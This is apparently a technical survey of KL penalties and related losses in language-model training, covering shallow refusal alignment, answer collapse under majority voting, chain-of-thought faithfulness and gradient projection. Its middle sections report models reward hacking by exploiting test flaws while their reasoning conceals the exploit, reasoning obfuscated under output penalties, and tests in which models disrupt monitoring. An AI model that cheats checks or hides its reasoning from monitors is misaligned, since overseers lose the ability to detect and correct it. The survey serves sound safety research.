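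| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, ordinary loss | Harmful responses, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths problems | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint worked about as well for Gemma. Across both models and three kinds of harmful fine-tuning, the highest remaining rate was 10.9 percent. Performance fell only slightly on most of the ordinary tasks, although Llama lost about a quarter of its improvement in maths. All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning, so they show that protecting the opening preserves refusals, but not that the same weights would suit a KL penalty in reward training.

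### No gradient once harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, explains mathematically why reward training concentrates on the opening. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given everything up to and including token t. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

Gₜ = E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ) ].

The covariance is over the model's possible next tokens, and the expectation is over the texts the model itself writes up to that point. The second term, ∇ log π, is the score function. If every next token leads to the same expected harm, hₜ doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. Young calls the last position that can still affect harm the "harm horizon" and proves that the reward gradient is zero at every position after it.

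Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request 10 percent of the time. In a fifth of those cases it later breaks off, and the scorer counts the response as harmless. The gradient on the logit for beginning to comply is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. The gradient on the later logit for continuing rather than breaking off is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016. If the model never broke off, the second gradient would be zero, because beginning to comply would already determine the score.

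The gradient at the later choice can also shrink while the outcome is still uncertain. If training reduces the rate of compliant openings to one in a thousand, that gradient falls to 0.00016. The model is still just as likely to continue after a compliant opening, but it reaches the later choice too rarely to learn from it.

Young extends the result to positions with a small influence on harm. The variance of hₜ, averaged over the preceding texts, measures how much position t determines harm, and these averaged variances sum to the total variance of harm. In the example, they are 0.058 for the opening and 0.016 for the later choice. The squared gradient at a position is at most a fixed multiple of the averaged variance there. When the weight on harm is small and each position has its own parameters, the average local shift at the optimum has a similar bound.

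Young concludes from this that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective and that better optimization can't deepen it. This follows where earlier tokens have already determined whether the answer is harmful, since an exact optimizer changes nothing where the choice of token doesn't affect the reward. But in Qi and colleagues' experiment, 43 percent of continuations were harmless even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, so the opening had not fully determined the outcome.

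Where the reward still depends on what the model writes next, the exact optimum shifts the model strongly, even if the model rarely reaches that point. Suppose the reference model has a 20 percent chance of breaking off a harmful response, and doing so raises the reward by one unit. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises that chance to 99.98 percent. A real model that doesn't learn this falls short of the optimum because its samples almost never reach that point. An average over the model's own responses wouldn't reveal the shortfall. The shift also depends on how responses are scored. If any harmful passage makes the whole response count as fully harmful, breaking off afterwards doesn't raise the reward.

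A real network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening also changes predictions at later tokens. Young proves that beyond the harm horizon these side effects have no correlation with harm. A large KL divergence late in a response therefore doesn't prove deeper safety. Besides KL divergence, he recommends measuring how likely the model is to recover at several points in a harmful answer. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this prediction.

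### Training a model to recover

Starting the model partway through a harmful answer and rewarding it for turning back can create a training signal later in the response. Young analyzes a penalty for failing to produce a recovery token, such as the start of an apology, after text that an attacker might supply. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimum adds the penalty's strength to the log-odds of recovery. A strength of 5 raises a recovery probability of 0.1 percent to 13 percent, and a strength of 6.9 raises it to 50 percent.

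Qi and colleagues had already tried a supervised version. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests, and half the time they placed the refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The chat model's own earlier responses to ordinary instructions served as a supervised anchor, with 80 percent of the weight in the loss. This training cut harmful continuations from 57.0 to 4.5 percent when the answer already began with forty harmful tokens. It also raised the KL divergence from the base model at later token positions. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

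Young expects deeper alignment to require more total divergence, and so to risk more damage to the model's abilities. But the increase in divergence could be tiny if the new shifts occur in texts the model almost never writes. The damage would come mainly from changes to shared weights, which also affect ordinary responses. A supervised anchor on ordinary instructions acts directly against those effects.

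### Confident continuations and safety reasoning

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which applies to supervised and preference training. They use "autoregressive consistency" for a language model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it with some confidence. The imitation push on a token is one minus its probability, so the later words of a refusal receive little push. They prove that the gradient becomes small wherever the base model gives the next token a probability close to 1.

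They checked this condition on 256 pairs of refusals and harmful answers. In two Llama base models, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, so the proof's assumption of near-certainty fits real refusals only loosely. At that probability, a single token still gets half of the largest possible push. The mechanism is still plausible, because the pushes can cancel over many examples if other wordings appear as often as the model predicts.

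Later tokens get no gradient in Young's account because they can't change the score, and in this account because the model already predicts them. Both mechanisms could operate in a model trained with rewards as well as supervised examples. Lyu and colleagues also show that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal can turn the response harmful, even after a long safe beginning. A safe opening therefore determines the outcome only when the model writes the whole response itself, and protecting the first five tokens doesn't protect against insertions. Training on the most damaging of several random insertions made their model more robust to them.

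When a model reasons before answering, safety rewards have more text to act on. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade four aspects of a response: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. All four can depend on words far beyond the opening, so Young's formula predicts a reward gradient at those later words too.

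Supervised fine-tuning could also change those later words. Sun and colleagues first fine-tune the model on safety reasoning written by a powerful reasoning model, and imitating another model can shift tokens throughout a response, as in the Alibaba team's comparison. Measuring the KL divergence at later positions after training would not separate this effect from that of reward.

### The choice to stop or try again

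A reasoning model that has reached an answer can submit it or try again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, treat sampling (writing an attempt) and decision (choosing whether to stop or retry) as separate skills, although the same network performs both. In practice, they identify a retry by phrases such as "Let me recompute".

Zhao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty restrains sampling heavily and leaves the decision almost free. In GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the reward treats sampling and decision alike. But the KL penalty adds up log-ratios, and an attempt of 300 tokens contributes 300 of them while the decision contributes one. If every token has shifted by a similar amount, the attempt incurs 300 times the penalty. This difference would help explain why reward training teaches models to correct themselves.

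The theorem correctly describes the total penalty, but a given shift incurs the same penalty at every token. Moving a stop-or-retry choice from 10 to 90 percent adds a penalty of β × 1.76, the same as an equal shift in the middle of an attempt. If the penalty is in the loss, the correction at the decision token doesn't depend on the number of other tokens. The assumption of similar shifts everywhere also conflicts with the evidence that reward training leaves most tokens nearly unchanged. If only ten of the 300 tokens have moved, the other 290 incur no penalty.

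When the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in the theorem, later penalties affect the choice to retry or stop, in addition to the penalty on the choice itself. The proof subtracts the expected penalty on the next attempt from the value of retrying. If an attempt typically accumulates 3 nats and β is 0.1, retrying adds an expected penalty of about 0.3 reward units, while stopping adds none. The penalty therefore discourages retries, and more strongly when attempts are longer and differ more from what the reference model would produce.

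Zhao and colleagues illustrate the imbalance with a small calculation in which each answer is eight tokens long. They get a penalty gradient of 0.186 for sampling, and 0.079 and 0.002 for the two decisions. But they multiply the log-ratio of the whole answer by eight when it is already a sum over the answer's tokens, so they count the same shift eight times. Without the extra factor, the gradients are 0.003 for sampling and 0.021 and 0.002 for the decisions, so the penalty acts mainly on one of the decisions.

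Changing one decision adds less to the KL penalty than rewriting hundreds of tokens, so if both would earn the same reward, training with the penalty favours changing the decision.

The experiments are more informative about self-correction than about the penalty. The team trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. One version learned by GRPO. The other two learned by imitating worked solutions, one with failed attempts and corrections included and one without them. The table gives percent accuracy on 100 problems of each size, where one factor has three digits and the other has the number of digits shown.

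| Training | 3 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 8 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Imitation, no retries | 75 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Imitation with retries | 96 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward training | 98 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

To separate the two skills, Zhao and colleagues estimated how often a first attempt was right, how often the model stopped after a right answer and how often it retried after a wrong one. The reward-trained model and the model trained to imitate retries both nearly always stopped after a right answer. After a wrong answer, the reward-trained model retried about 40 to 60 percent of the time, even on large problems, while the imitation model's retry rate fell towards zero as the problems grew.

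Retrying can raise accuracy substantially. If 20 percent of attempts are right, a model that always stops after a right answer and retries after half of its wrong ones ends up right 33 percent of the time. But on the largest problems the imitation model was hardly ever right, so much of the gap there must come from better attempts. The claim that reward training's advantage lies mainly in decisions about whether to retry is more convincing for medium-sized problems.

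None of this tests the KL explanation. Reward training used a single penalty weight, β = 0.001, so even a 1.76-nat shift incurs a penalty of only 0.0018 reward units. The penalty was also applied in the loss, using the k3 estimator, whereas the theorem assumes a penalty in the reward. A test would vary β, or penalize the decision tokens separately, and check whether the model's retrying changed.

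### Final answers under a majority vote

Final answers are the clearest case of training going wrong in a few tokens while overall divergence stays low. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies RLVR without an answer key. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Accuracy usually improves at first, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, but it collapses with longer training.

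In one run, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering "1" to nearly every question. The reward, which also included a point for correct formatting, rose from 1.35 to almost its maximum of 2. Accuracy fell from 44 to 2.4 percent, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. The overall KL divergence from the reference model stayed low, but it rose sharply at the answer tokens and much more slowly in the reasoning.

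According to a lemma in the paper, this pattern arises because the k3 penalty adds up over all the tokens in the response, while the majority-vote reward depends only on the answer. A model can therefore make its answers agree by shifting the few answer tokens, while forcing all its reasoning into a fixed form would be penalized at hundreds of positions.

Suppose a fixed piece of reasoning has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 under the reference model. Always writing it would add 150 nats to the KL divergence. Leaving the reasoning alone and always writing an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times would add 13.8 nats. With the β of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used, the penalties would be 0.75 and 0.07 of a reward unit. Only the penalty for changing the answer is small compared with the single point that agreement can earn.

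But the lemma compares only two strategies, and a third can have a lower KL divergence. Suppose the reference model's reasoning leads to the answer "1" in 2 percent of responses. In the other 98 percent, it leads to a different result, after which the model writes "1" once in a million times. Forcing "1" without changing the reasoning adds 13.5 nats of KL divergence, while always choosing the kind of reasoning that leads to "1" adds only 3.9. An exact optimizer of the usual KL objective would change the reasoning, so the lemma's KL argument alone can't explain why the collapse happened in the answer tokens.

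The rest of the paper's analysis better explains the choice of tokens. The output layer uses the same weights for a given answer token on every question, so when "1" wins a vote, the update makes it slightly more likely on all questions, which helps it win more votes. Once all eight responses agree, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the model. By Young's formula, the answer tokens get a direct reward gradient only when the reasoning leaves the answer uncertain. This feedback loop therefore probably starts on questions the model can't reliably solve and spreads through the shared weights.

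The KL penalty does little to reverse the collapse. For a token that has become more probable, the k3 gradient has a coefficient of at most 1, which is multiplied here by 0.005. The correction to the token's logit is also proportional to one minus the token's probability, which is almost zero once the model always writes "1". The correction would be strong only if the model sampled a different answer.

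### Masking the answer

Ye and colleagues use the answers to compute the reward but mask the reward gradient, multiplying it by 0 on the answer tokens and by 1 everywhere else. Training then has to increase the reward by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. The answer can still change, because it depends on the reasoning and the shared weights.

The paper gives two versions of the objective. The main text masks only the reward term, so the KL penalty still holds the answer tokens near the reference model. The proof in the appendix also masks the penalty, so neither term acts directly on the answer tokens. Keeping the penalty seems safer if the aim is to prevent drift.

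The full method also rewards each answer with the fraction of votes it received instead of all or nothing, and the model adds votes by comparing pairs of its own solutions. The table shows average percentage scores over nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Full method without mask | Full method | Trained on correct answers |
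|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Removing the mask lowers the averages by only about half a point to a point. But the averages use the best checkpoint for methods that collapsed late in training, so they don't show most of the mask's effect. With Qwen3-14B-Base, majority voting reached 79.8 percent on a mathematics validation set and then fell to 75.1, while the masked method peaked at 80.6 and finished at 80.3.

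Another experiment varied how much of the reward gradient reached the answer tokens. At a quarter of full strength, training was about as stable as with the complete mask. At half strength, accuracy slowly declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. This is good evidence that reward pressure on the answer tokens causes the collapse, because nothing else about the reward had changed.

The mask also helped on a writing task that rewarded confident predictions in the answer span. Without it, the model soon answered nearly every prompt with three dots. The score dropped at first when the mask was used, but then recovered.

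The team tried rewarding the reasoning directly, but accuracy collapsed within about 40 updates with each of three reward models that score the steps of a solution. Masking also leaves the vote unchanged, so a popular wrong answer still gets more reward than an unpopular right one. Ye and colleagues argue that the KL penalty keeps the reasoning from collapsing too, because the penalty grows with the length of the reasoning. That argument holds if the reasoning collapses into a fixed script, but not if it shifts towards reasoning that the reference model already produces and that ends in the popular answer. No such collapse appeared in their runs of up to ten passes through the training questions.

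## Reasoning text and final output under one penalty

Masking the answer tokens treats a response as two parts, and many current models already write that way. Reasoning models produce a step-by-step chain of thought (CoT) before their final output (Frontier Model Forum, *Issue Brief*, 2026). The reward often depends only on the output, while the usual KL penalty also covers the reasoning.

People and automated monitors read a model's reasoning to learn how the model reached its output, and especially whether it cheated. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model then does. For example, the reasoning is unfaithful if it describes an honest solution but the model then outputs a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

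Rewarding only the output still changes the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, training effectively searches for the reasoning that most helps a model reach a high-reward answer. So the reward favours writing out a plan to cheat if the model can't cheat without one, but has no effect on whether the plan appears if the model can cheat just as well without it.

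Results vary even without a KL penalty. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with rewards for accuracy and format only. They added hints to test questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score was the judge's true-positive rate times its true-negative rate. With training on maths alone, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then ended 0.04 below that peak after 800 steps. With a broad mix of tasks, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

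### Exploits that the reasoning stops mentioning

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a KL penalty can make reasoning less faithful (*Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, June 2026).

The researchers trained models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The test environment had three known flaws, each of which let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The system prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. The training environment came from the team's earlier study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), where passing the tests earned four times as much reward as putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The reward did not depend on the reasoning's content.

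The team trained Olmo-3-32b, an open model, with three random seeds. For each seed, they compared training without a KL penalty to training with β = 0.02, keeping everything else the same. The models learned to exploit the flaws either way. With the penalty, though, their reasoning was consistently less faithful, and they typically reasoned about the real problem before cheating in the output. In a single-seed check on Qwen-2.5-32b, about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

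The penalty therefore failed to prevent the reward hacking and made it harder to see. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent reward hacking.

### How a small penalty can remove the plan

UK AISI's preferred explanation is suppression. Training on the reward teaches the model to use an exploit, and once the model can do so without reasoning about it, the reward no longer favours reasoning that describes the exploit. The KL penalty still applies to the reasoning and pulls it back to its ordinary form, in which the model tries to solve the problem.

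Suppose the reference model plans an exploit in one response out of 1,000. After planning one, it carries it out half the time, and after ordinary reasoning it uses an exploit once in 10,000 times. Each success earns a reward of 1. Partway through training, the model plans exploits in half its responses but otherwise behaves as before. The average reward push on the logit for planning is then

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.0001) = 0.125.

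With the k3 estimator in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, the penalty pushes that logit down by β times the change in probability, or 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.001) ≈ 0.01. The reward pushes it up more than twelve times as strongly, so planning becomes more common.

After more training, the model uses the exploit every time, whatever its reasoning contains. Planning no longer affects the reward, so the reward no longer reinforces it. The penalty still makes planning less likely, so the plan gradually disappears from the reasoning while the exploit stays in the output.

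Between these extremes, how often the model plans depends on how much planning helps. If planning raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, the two forces balance when the model plans in 80 percent of its responses. If it helps by only two points, they balance at about 3 percent.

The KL penalty can matter even though it made up only 2 to 3 percent of the loss in the experiments. That percentage compares the absolute size of each term. Much of the reward term can consist of pushes that cancel over many samples, whereas the penalty pulls the plan in the same direction every time. UK AISI cites earlier work by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a contribution of 1 percent was enough to constrain exploration.

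There is good evidence that these exploits don't need written reasoning. The same three worked on every problem, so a model could memorize them. A reader commenting on Golechha and colleagues' March study reported deleting all the reasoning from a released model's responses and letting it continue. The model used an exploit in all 20 samples, although without the reasoning it failed badly at solving the actual problems. UK AISI also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini in several environments with known flaws. These models could almost always find an exploit without reasoning, though they would not normally use one.

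Reasoning can also become unfaithful without a KL penalty, as Qwen's 70 percent result without one shows. In some of the March runs, the team combined the prompt with earlier training on documents about the exploits. Olmo-3-32b then used exploits without mentioning them, even though that training pipeline set β to zero. The team used a simple word search to detect mentions in those runs, so it may have missed indirect descriptions.

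### The exact penalty would often keep the plan

UK AISI treats the KL penalty as an implicit reward on every token of the reasoning. It draws on a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who divide the reward into one part for the output and another for the reasoning. The two parts conflict if reasoning that earns a high reward cannot describe the computation needed for a high-reward output. The framework predicts that this conflict leads to unfaithful or obscure reasoning, and UK AISI argues that a KL penalty can create it even when no explicit reward is computed from the reasoning.

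However, this doesn't follow from the KL objective alone. The exact optimum raises the probability of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so it keeps the reference model's proportions among them. In the example above, the reference model uses an exploit with a plan in 5 of 10,000 responses and without one in about 1 of 10,000. An exact optimizer would make exploits much more common but would still describe the plan in about five of every six exploits.

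Always planning an exploit and then using it adds 6.9 nats of divergence in the reasoning and 0.7 in the output, for a total of 7.6. Always using an exploit after ordinary reasoning adds almost nothing in the reasoning but 9.2 nats in the output, because the reference model would hardly ever write such a program at that point. The exact penalty over the whole response is therefore lower for the faithful version.

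A per-token KL loss doesn't account for how an early token affects later shifts from the reference model, so it doesn't capture this advantage of planning. UK AISI put its KL penalty in the loss, as trainers usually do, so some of the unfaithfulness may come from this choice. Putting the penalty in the reward instead, using the k1 estimator of KL, would test this.

The exact penalty doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning either. If the reference model's rare exploits usually come without a plan in the reasoning text, an exact optimizer would preserve that pattern.

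### Penalizing only the output

If the KL penalty on the reasoning tokens makes the reasoning unfaithful, removing it should help. UK AISI applied the penalty only to the output tokens, and the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half. This is the best evidence for suppression, because the reward and the penalty on the output stayed the same. But about half the reasoning was still unfaithful, so suppression can't be the whole explanation. The model may have memorized the exploits or kept a habit of reasoning about honest solutions from its earlier training.

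A second remedy worked better. The researchers kept the KL penalty on all tokens but subtracted 0.5 from the reward when a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful. A successful exploit earned 4 points. The reasoning became almost entirely faithful. However, this method trains directly on the reasoning, so a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest about how it works. The researchers are unsure how serious that risk is.

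They also measured the KL divergence separately for reasoning and output. The divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in the model with unfaithful reasoning than in the model with the faithfulness penalty. Suppression would produce this result, but so would anything else that makes the reasoning look ordinary. A low average KL over a long response could therefore be a bad sign, if the reasoning has returned to normal while a short output has changed completely.

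The models with faithful reasoning were misaligned about three times as often on separate tests. Most of the signal in the March study came from two of these tests, in which a model could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. UK AISI suggests that a model which reasons openly about cheating may absorb the behaviour more deeply, while one that cheats without reasoning about it may only have memorized a trick. The model trained with both the KL and faithfulness penalties also had a high rate of misalignment, so the KL penalty doesn't lower misalignment simply by keeping a model close to its reference model.

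This finding calls for caution. In the March study, Olmo-3-32b's average rate with one style of prompt was 8.6 percent without a KL penalty and 4.4 percent at β = 0.1, so even the higher rates were fairly low. Golechha and colleagues also note that misalignment is harder to detect in a model that doesn't reason openly about its goals, which could account for part of the gap. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) found that learning to exploit rewards need not produce severe misalignment.

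### How pressure on outputs reaches the reasoning

A penalty applied only to the output can also change the reasoning text. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026), Drori and colleagues penalised outputs that revealed unwanted behaviour and found that the reasoning often stopped revealing it too, an effect they call feedback spillover. They did not study KL penalties.

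Penalizing the final output can also make the reasoning look more innocent, for two reasons. First, the same weights produce both texts, so training a model to write innocent-looking outputs can make everything it writes look more innocent. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, which avoids the penalty, so training reinforces that reasoning.

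The team's earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, includes a discussion that separates the two causes in the policy gradient. Let g_R be the gradient of the log-probability of the reasoning and g_O that of the output given the reasoning. If r_task is the reward for the task and r_pen is the penalty, written as a negative reward, the ordinary update is

(r_task + r_pen) g_R + (r_task + r_pen) g_O.

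The penalty looks only at the output, but the term r_pen g_R applies it to the reasoning as well. Drori and colleagues' first mitigation, reward targeting, removes that term:

r_task g_R + (r_task + r_pen) g_O.

This does not remove the effect of shared weights, since g_O still changes the network that writes the reasoning. The second mitigation, "mind and face", therefore uses one model for the reasoning and another for the output. It needs at most about twice the computation of a single model, and in one setting it made training runs 30 percent longer.

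In the research note, Qwen3-4B had to submit the answer to a puzzle through a checking program. The researchers had changed the correct answers at random, so the model could pass only by reading the checker's code or altering it. A language model penalized any output that mentioned reading the code. Early in training, the model said in its reasoning that it had read the code. Later, it read the code, then wrote as if it were working out the puzzle again.

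The average pass rate was 93.8 percent without the penalty and 82.6 percent with it, so some of the drop in open discussion may reflect less cheating. A run four times as long reached 87 percent while the reasoning mentioned the code even less, which suggests the performance loss can shrink with more training. In a variant that penalized the phrase "ground truth", the phrase also almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model typically wrote "answer" instead.

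The ICLR paper tested both mitigations in three settings and averaged each result over ten runs.

| Setting | Effect of the output penalty on the reasoning | Both mitigations together |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting an answer through a checker, Qwen3-8B | Fewer mentions of reading the checker's code | Spillover gone, reward still high |
| Factoring a polynomial's derivative, Qwen-14B | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
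| Answering questions with the answer given in a hint, Qwen3-4B | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions restored, but reward close to zero |

At most the first two settings support the abstract's claim that the mitigations improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. In the third, each mitigation also lowered the reward when used alone. The polynomial setting shows that pressure on the output can change the reasoning, but not that the model hid anything, because it actually stopped writing out the expanded derivative.

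All these settings make spillover easy to produce, because the models are small, the penalties target what a model reveals, and cheating is the only way to succeed in the checker task. Critics discussing the research note raised several of these points and suggested that larger models may show less spillover because they distinguish more sharply between reasoning and output. The team replied that it had not needed to search hard for the effect.

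Spillover through shared weights could explain part of the unfaithfulness that remained when UK AISI penalized only the output. A KL penalty on the output makes the model less likely to write the exploit's code, and the same weight changes may make it less likely to mention exploits in its reasoning, though neither team tested this.

A KL penalty could have the opposite effect through the text itself. If a trainer subtracts the output's KL from the reward and also credits it to the reasoning, training favours reasoning that makes the reference model more likely to write the same output. In the earlier example, the exploit adds 0.7 nats to the output's KL after a plan and 9.2 after ordinary reasoning, so the penalty would favour writing the plan. Reward targeting would remove this useful pressure.

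### The case for penalizing the reasoning

Developers have a good reason to keep some pressure on the reasoning, because a reward on the output alone doesn't require the reasoning to stay in one language or even make sense to people. *Open-weight training practices and implications for CoT monitorability* (2025) reviews how developers of open models deal with this. DeepSeek filtered R1's training examples for readability and rewarded the model for reasoning in a consistent language. Alibaba removed incomprehensible reasoning from Qwen3's training examples, along with guesswork and reasoning that contradicted the final answer.

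A KL penalty helps keep reasoning readable without anyone having to define readable text, because it keeps the model close to a reference model that already writes that way. But readable reasoning can still be unfaithful. UK AISI's models wrote clear, sensible accounts of honest problem-solving before they cheated. Dropping the penalty might keep the plan to cheat visible for a while, but the text could then drift until no monitor can follow it. UK AISI used one main penalty strength and did not look for the lowest value that keeps the reasoning readable, so its experiments don't settle how to balance these risks.

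Other indirect pressures can even improve faithfulness. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that penalizing long reasoning in maths training made two small models more faithful on a separate test with hints, and that faithfulness increased more as their reasoning got shorter.

### How far the finding extends

UK AISI calls its work preliminary. The main result rests on three seeds of one model and one seed of another, with three fixed exploits that worked on every problem. Real training environments may have flaws that are harder to exploit without reasoning, and the reward would then protect the reasoning that plans the exploit. The measurements also depend on a language model's judgement of whether reasoning and output match. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues instead measure whether a monitor can predict a key hidden variable from the reasoning. That kind of test would show whether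 reasoning that doesn't openly mention an exploit still carries useful information.

It is also unclear how many developers use such a penalty on reasoning. UK AISI notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot have used a KL penalty or something close to it, but the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of zero for its reasoning model. The leading American companies don't publish these details.

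For this reason, UK AISI argues that companies that say they don't train on the chain of thought should also disclose indirect pressures such as KL penalties. Even direct pressure can go unnoticed. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 percent of training episodes.

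## Supervised anchors and conflicting gradients

A supervised anchor trains the model on separate text, so it can protect behaviour that the reward tasks don't involve. But it also adds a second gradient on the same weights, which can conflict with the reward gradient.

### From pretraining text to joint training

For InstructGPT, OpenAI multiplied the imitation gradient from pretraining documents by 27.8 before adding it to the reward gradient. This repaired most of the damage to benchmark scores. Even a KL weight a hundred times the default did not repair it, probably because the penalty covered answers to users' prompts and the benchmarks tested other things, such as reading comprehension.

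The ranking can also reverse, with a KL penalty preventing more forgetting than old examples do. *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps, taking seven groups of apps one after another. It measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on each earlier group between learning it and the end of training. The drop was 5.73 points with supervised fine-tuning alone, 3.11 with 5 percent of the old examples mixed in, and 1.01 with a KL penalty. All seven groups involve tapping and typing on similar screens, so staying close to the old model on one group may well have preserved accuracy on the others.

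*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, that protection depends on what the supervised data contain. Supervised training on maths alone cut the model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 31 to 15 percent, and training on four subjects in sequence cut it to 9 percent. Applying the same method to all four subjects mixed together, so that every update included logic puzzles, raised logic accuracy to 34 percent.

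Much recent work on joint training uses the supervised loss to teach rather than to preserve. In *CGL*, the model imitates a demonstration when none of its own attempts earns full reward. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a model guess a text's label, reason about it and then answer. A supervised loss trains the guess and a reward trains the rest. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines reward with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model reads written advice about the task and scores the tokens that the model chose without seeing that advice. None of these losses is an anchor on trusted data, but they raise the same problem of combining two gradients.

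### Gradient conflict and projection

Let r be the direction in which the reward would move the model's weights and a the direction in which the anchor would move them, with each term's strength already included. Ordinary training moves along r + a. For a small step of size η, the anchor objective improves by about

η ( ‖a‖² + ⟨a, r⟩ ),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and ⟨a, r⟩ is the inner product. The reward objective improves by η ( ‖r‖² + ⟨a, r⟩ ). If the inner product is negative, each objective advances more slowly than it would alone. This is gradient conflict. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

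The idea comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. To stop r from working against a, subtract some multiple c of a from it and choose c so that the result is perpendicular to a:

⟨r − c a, a⟩ = 0, which gives c = ⟨r, a⟩ / ‖a‖².

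When the reward gradient r and the anchor gradient a conflict, PCGrad replaces r with r′ = r − ( ⟨r, a⟩ / ‖a‖² ) a. It projects a against the original r in the same way and adds the two results. If the gradients don't conflict, it adds them unchanged.

The vectors r = (4, −2) and a = (1, 3) have inner product −2. The table compares several ways of combining them, with progress measured per unit of η.

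| Rule | Update | Progress on reward | Progress on anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (5, 1) | 18 | 8 |
| PCGrad, projecting both | (5.6, 1.4) | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Protect reward, projecting the anchor | (5.4, 0.8) | 20 | 7.8 |
| Protect anchor, projecting the reward | (5.2, 1.6) | 17.6 | 10 |
| Drop the anchor | (4, −2) | 20 | −2 |

Part of PCGrad's apparent gain on both objectives comes from taking a longer step. When the steps are the same length, PCGrad is slightly slower than the plain sum on the reward and slightly faster on the anchor. Protecting one gradient always reduces progress on the other objective, so the anchor makes less progress when the reward gradient is protected than it does under the plain sum.

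Yu, Kumar and colleagues expected gradient conflict to cause trouble when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with strong curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. Under those conditions, a step can help the dominant task less, and hurt the other task more, than the gradients predict. They did not claim that conflict is harmful in itself.

### What projection optimizes

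Training on a weighted sum of losses minimizes that sum, but training with projected gradients no longer does. Suppose the reward pushes a parameter with strength 4 and the anchor pushes it back with strength 1. Under the plain sum, the parameter keeps moving with strength 3, as the developer's chosen loss weights imply. PCGrad projects both gradients to zero, so the parameter stops moving.

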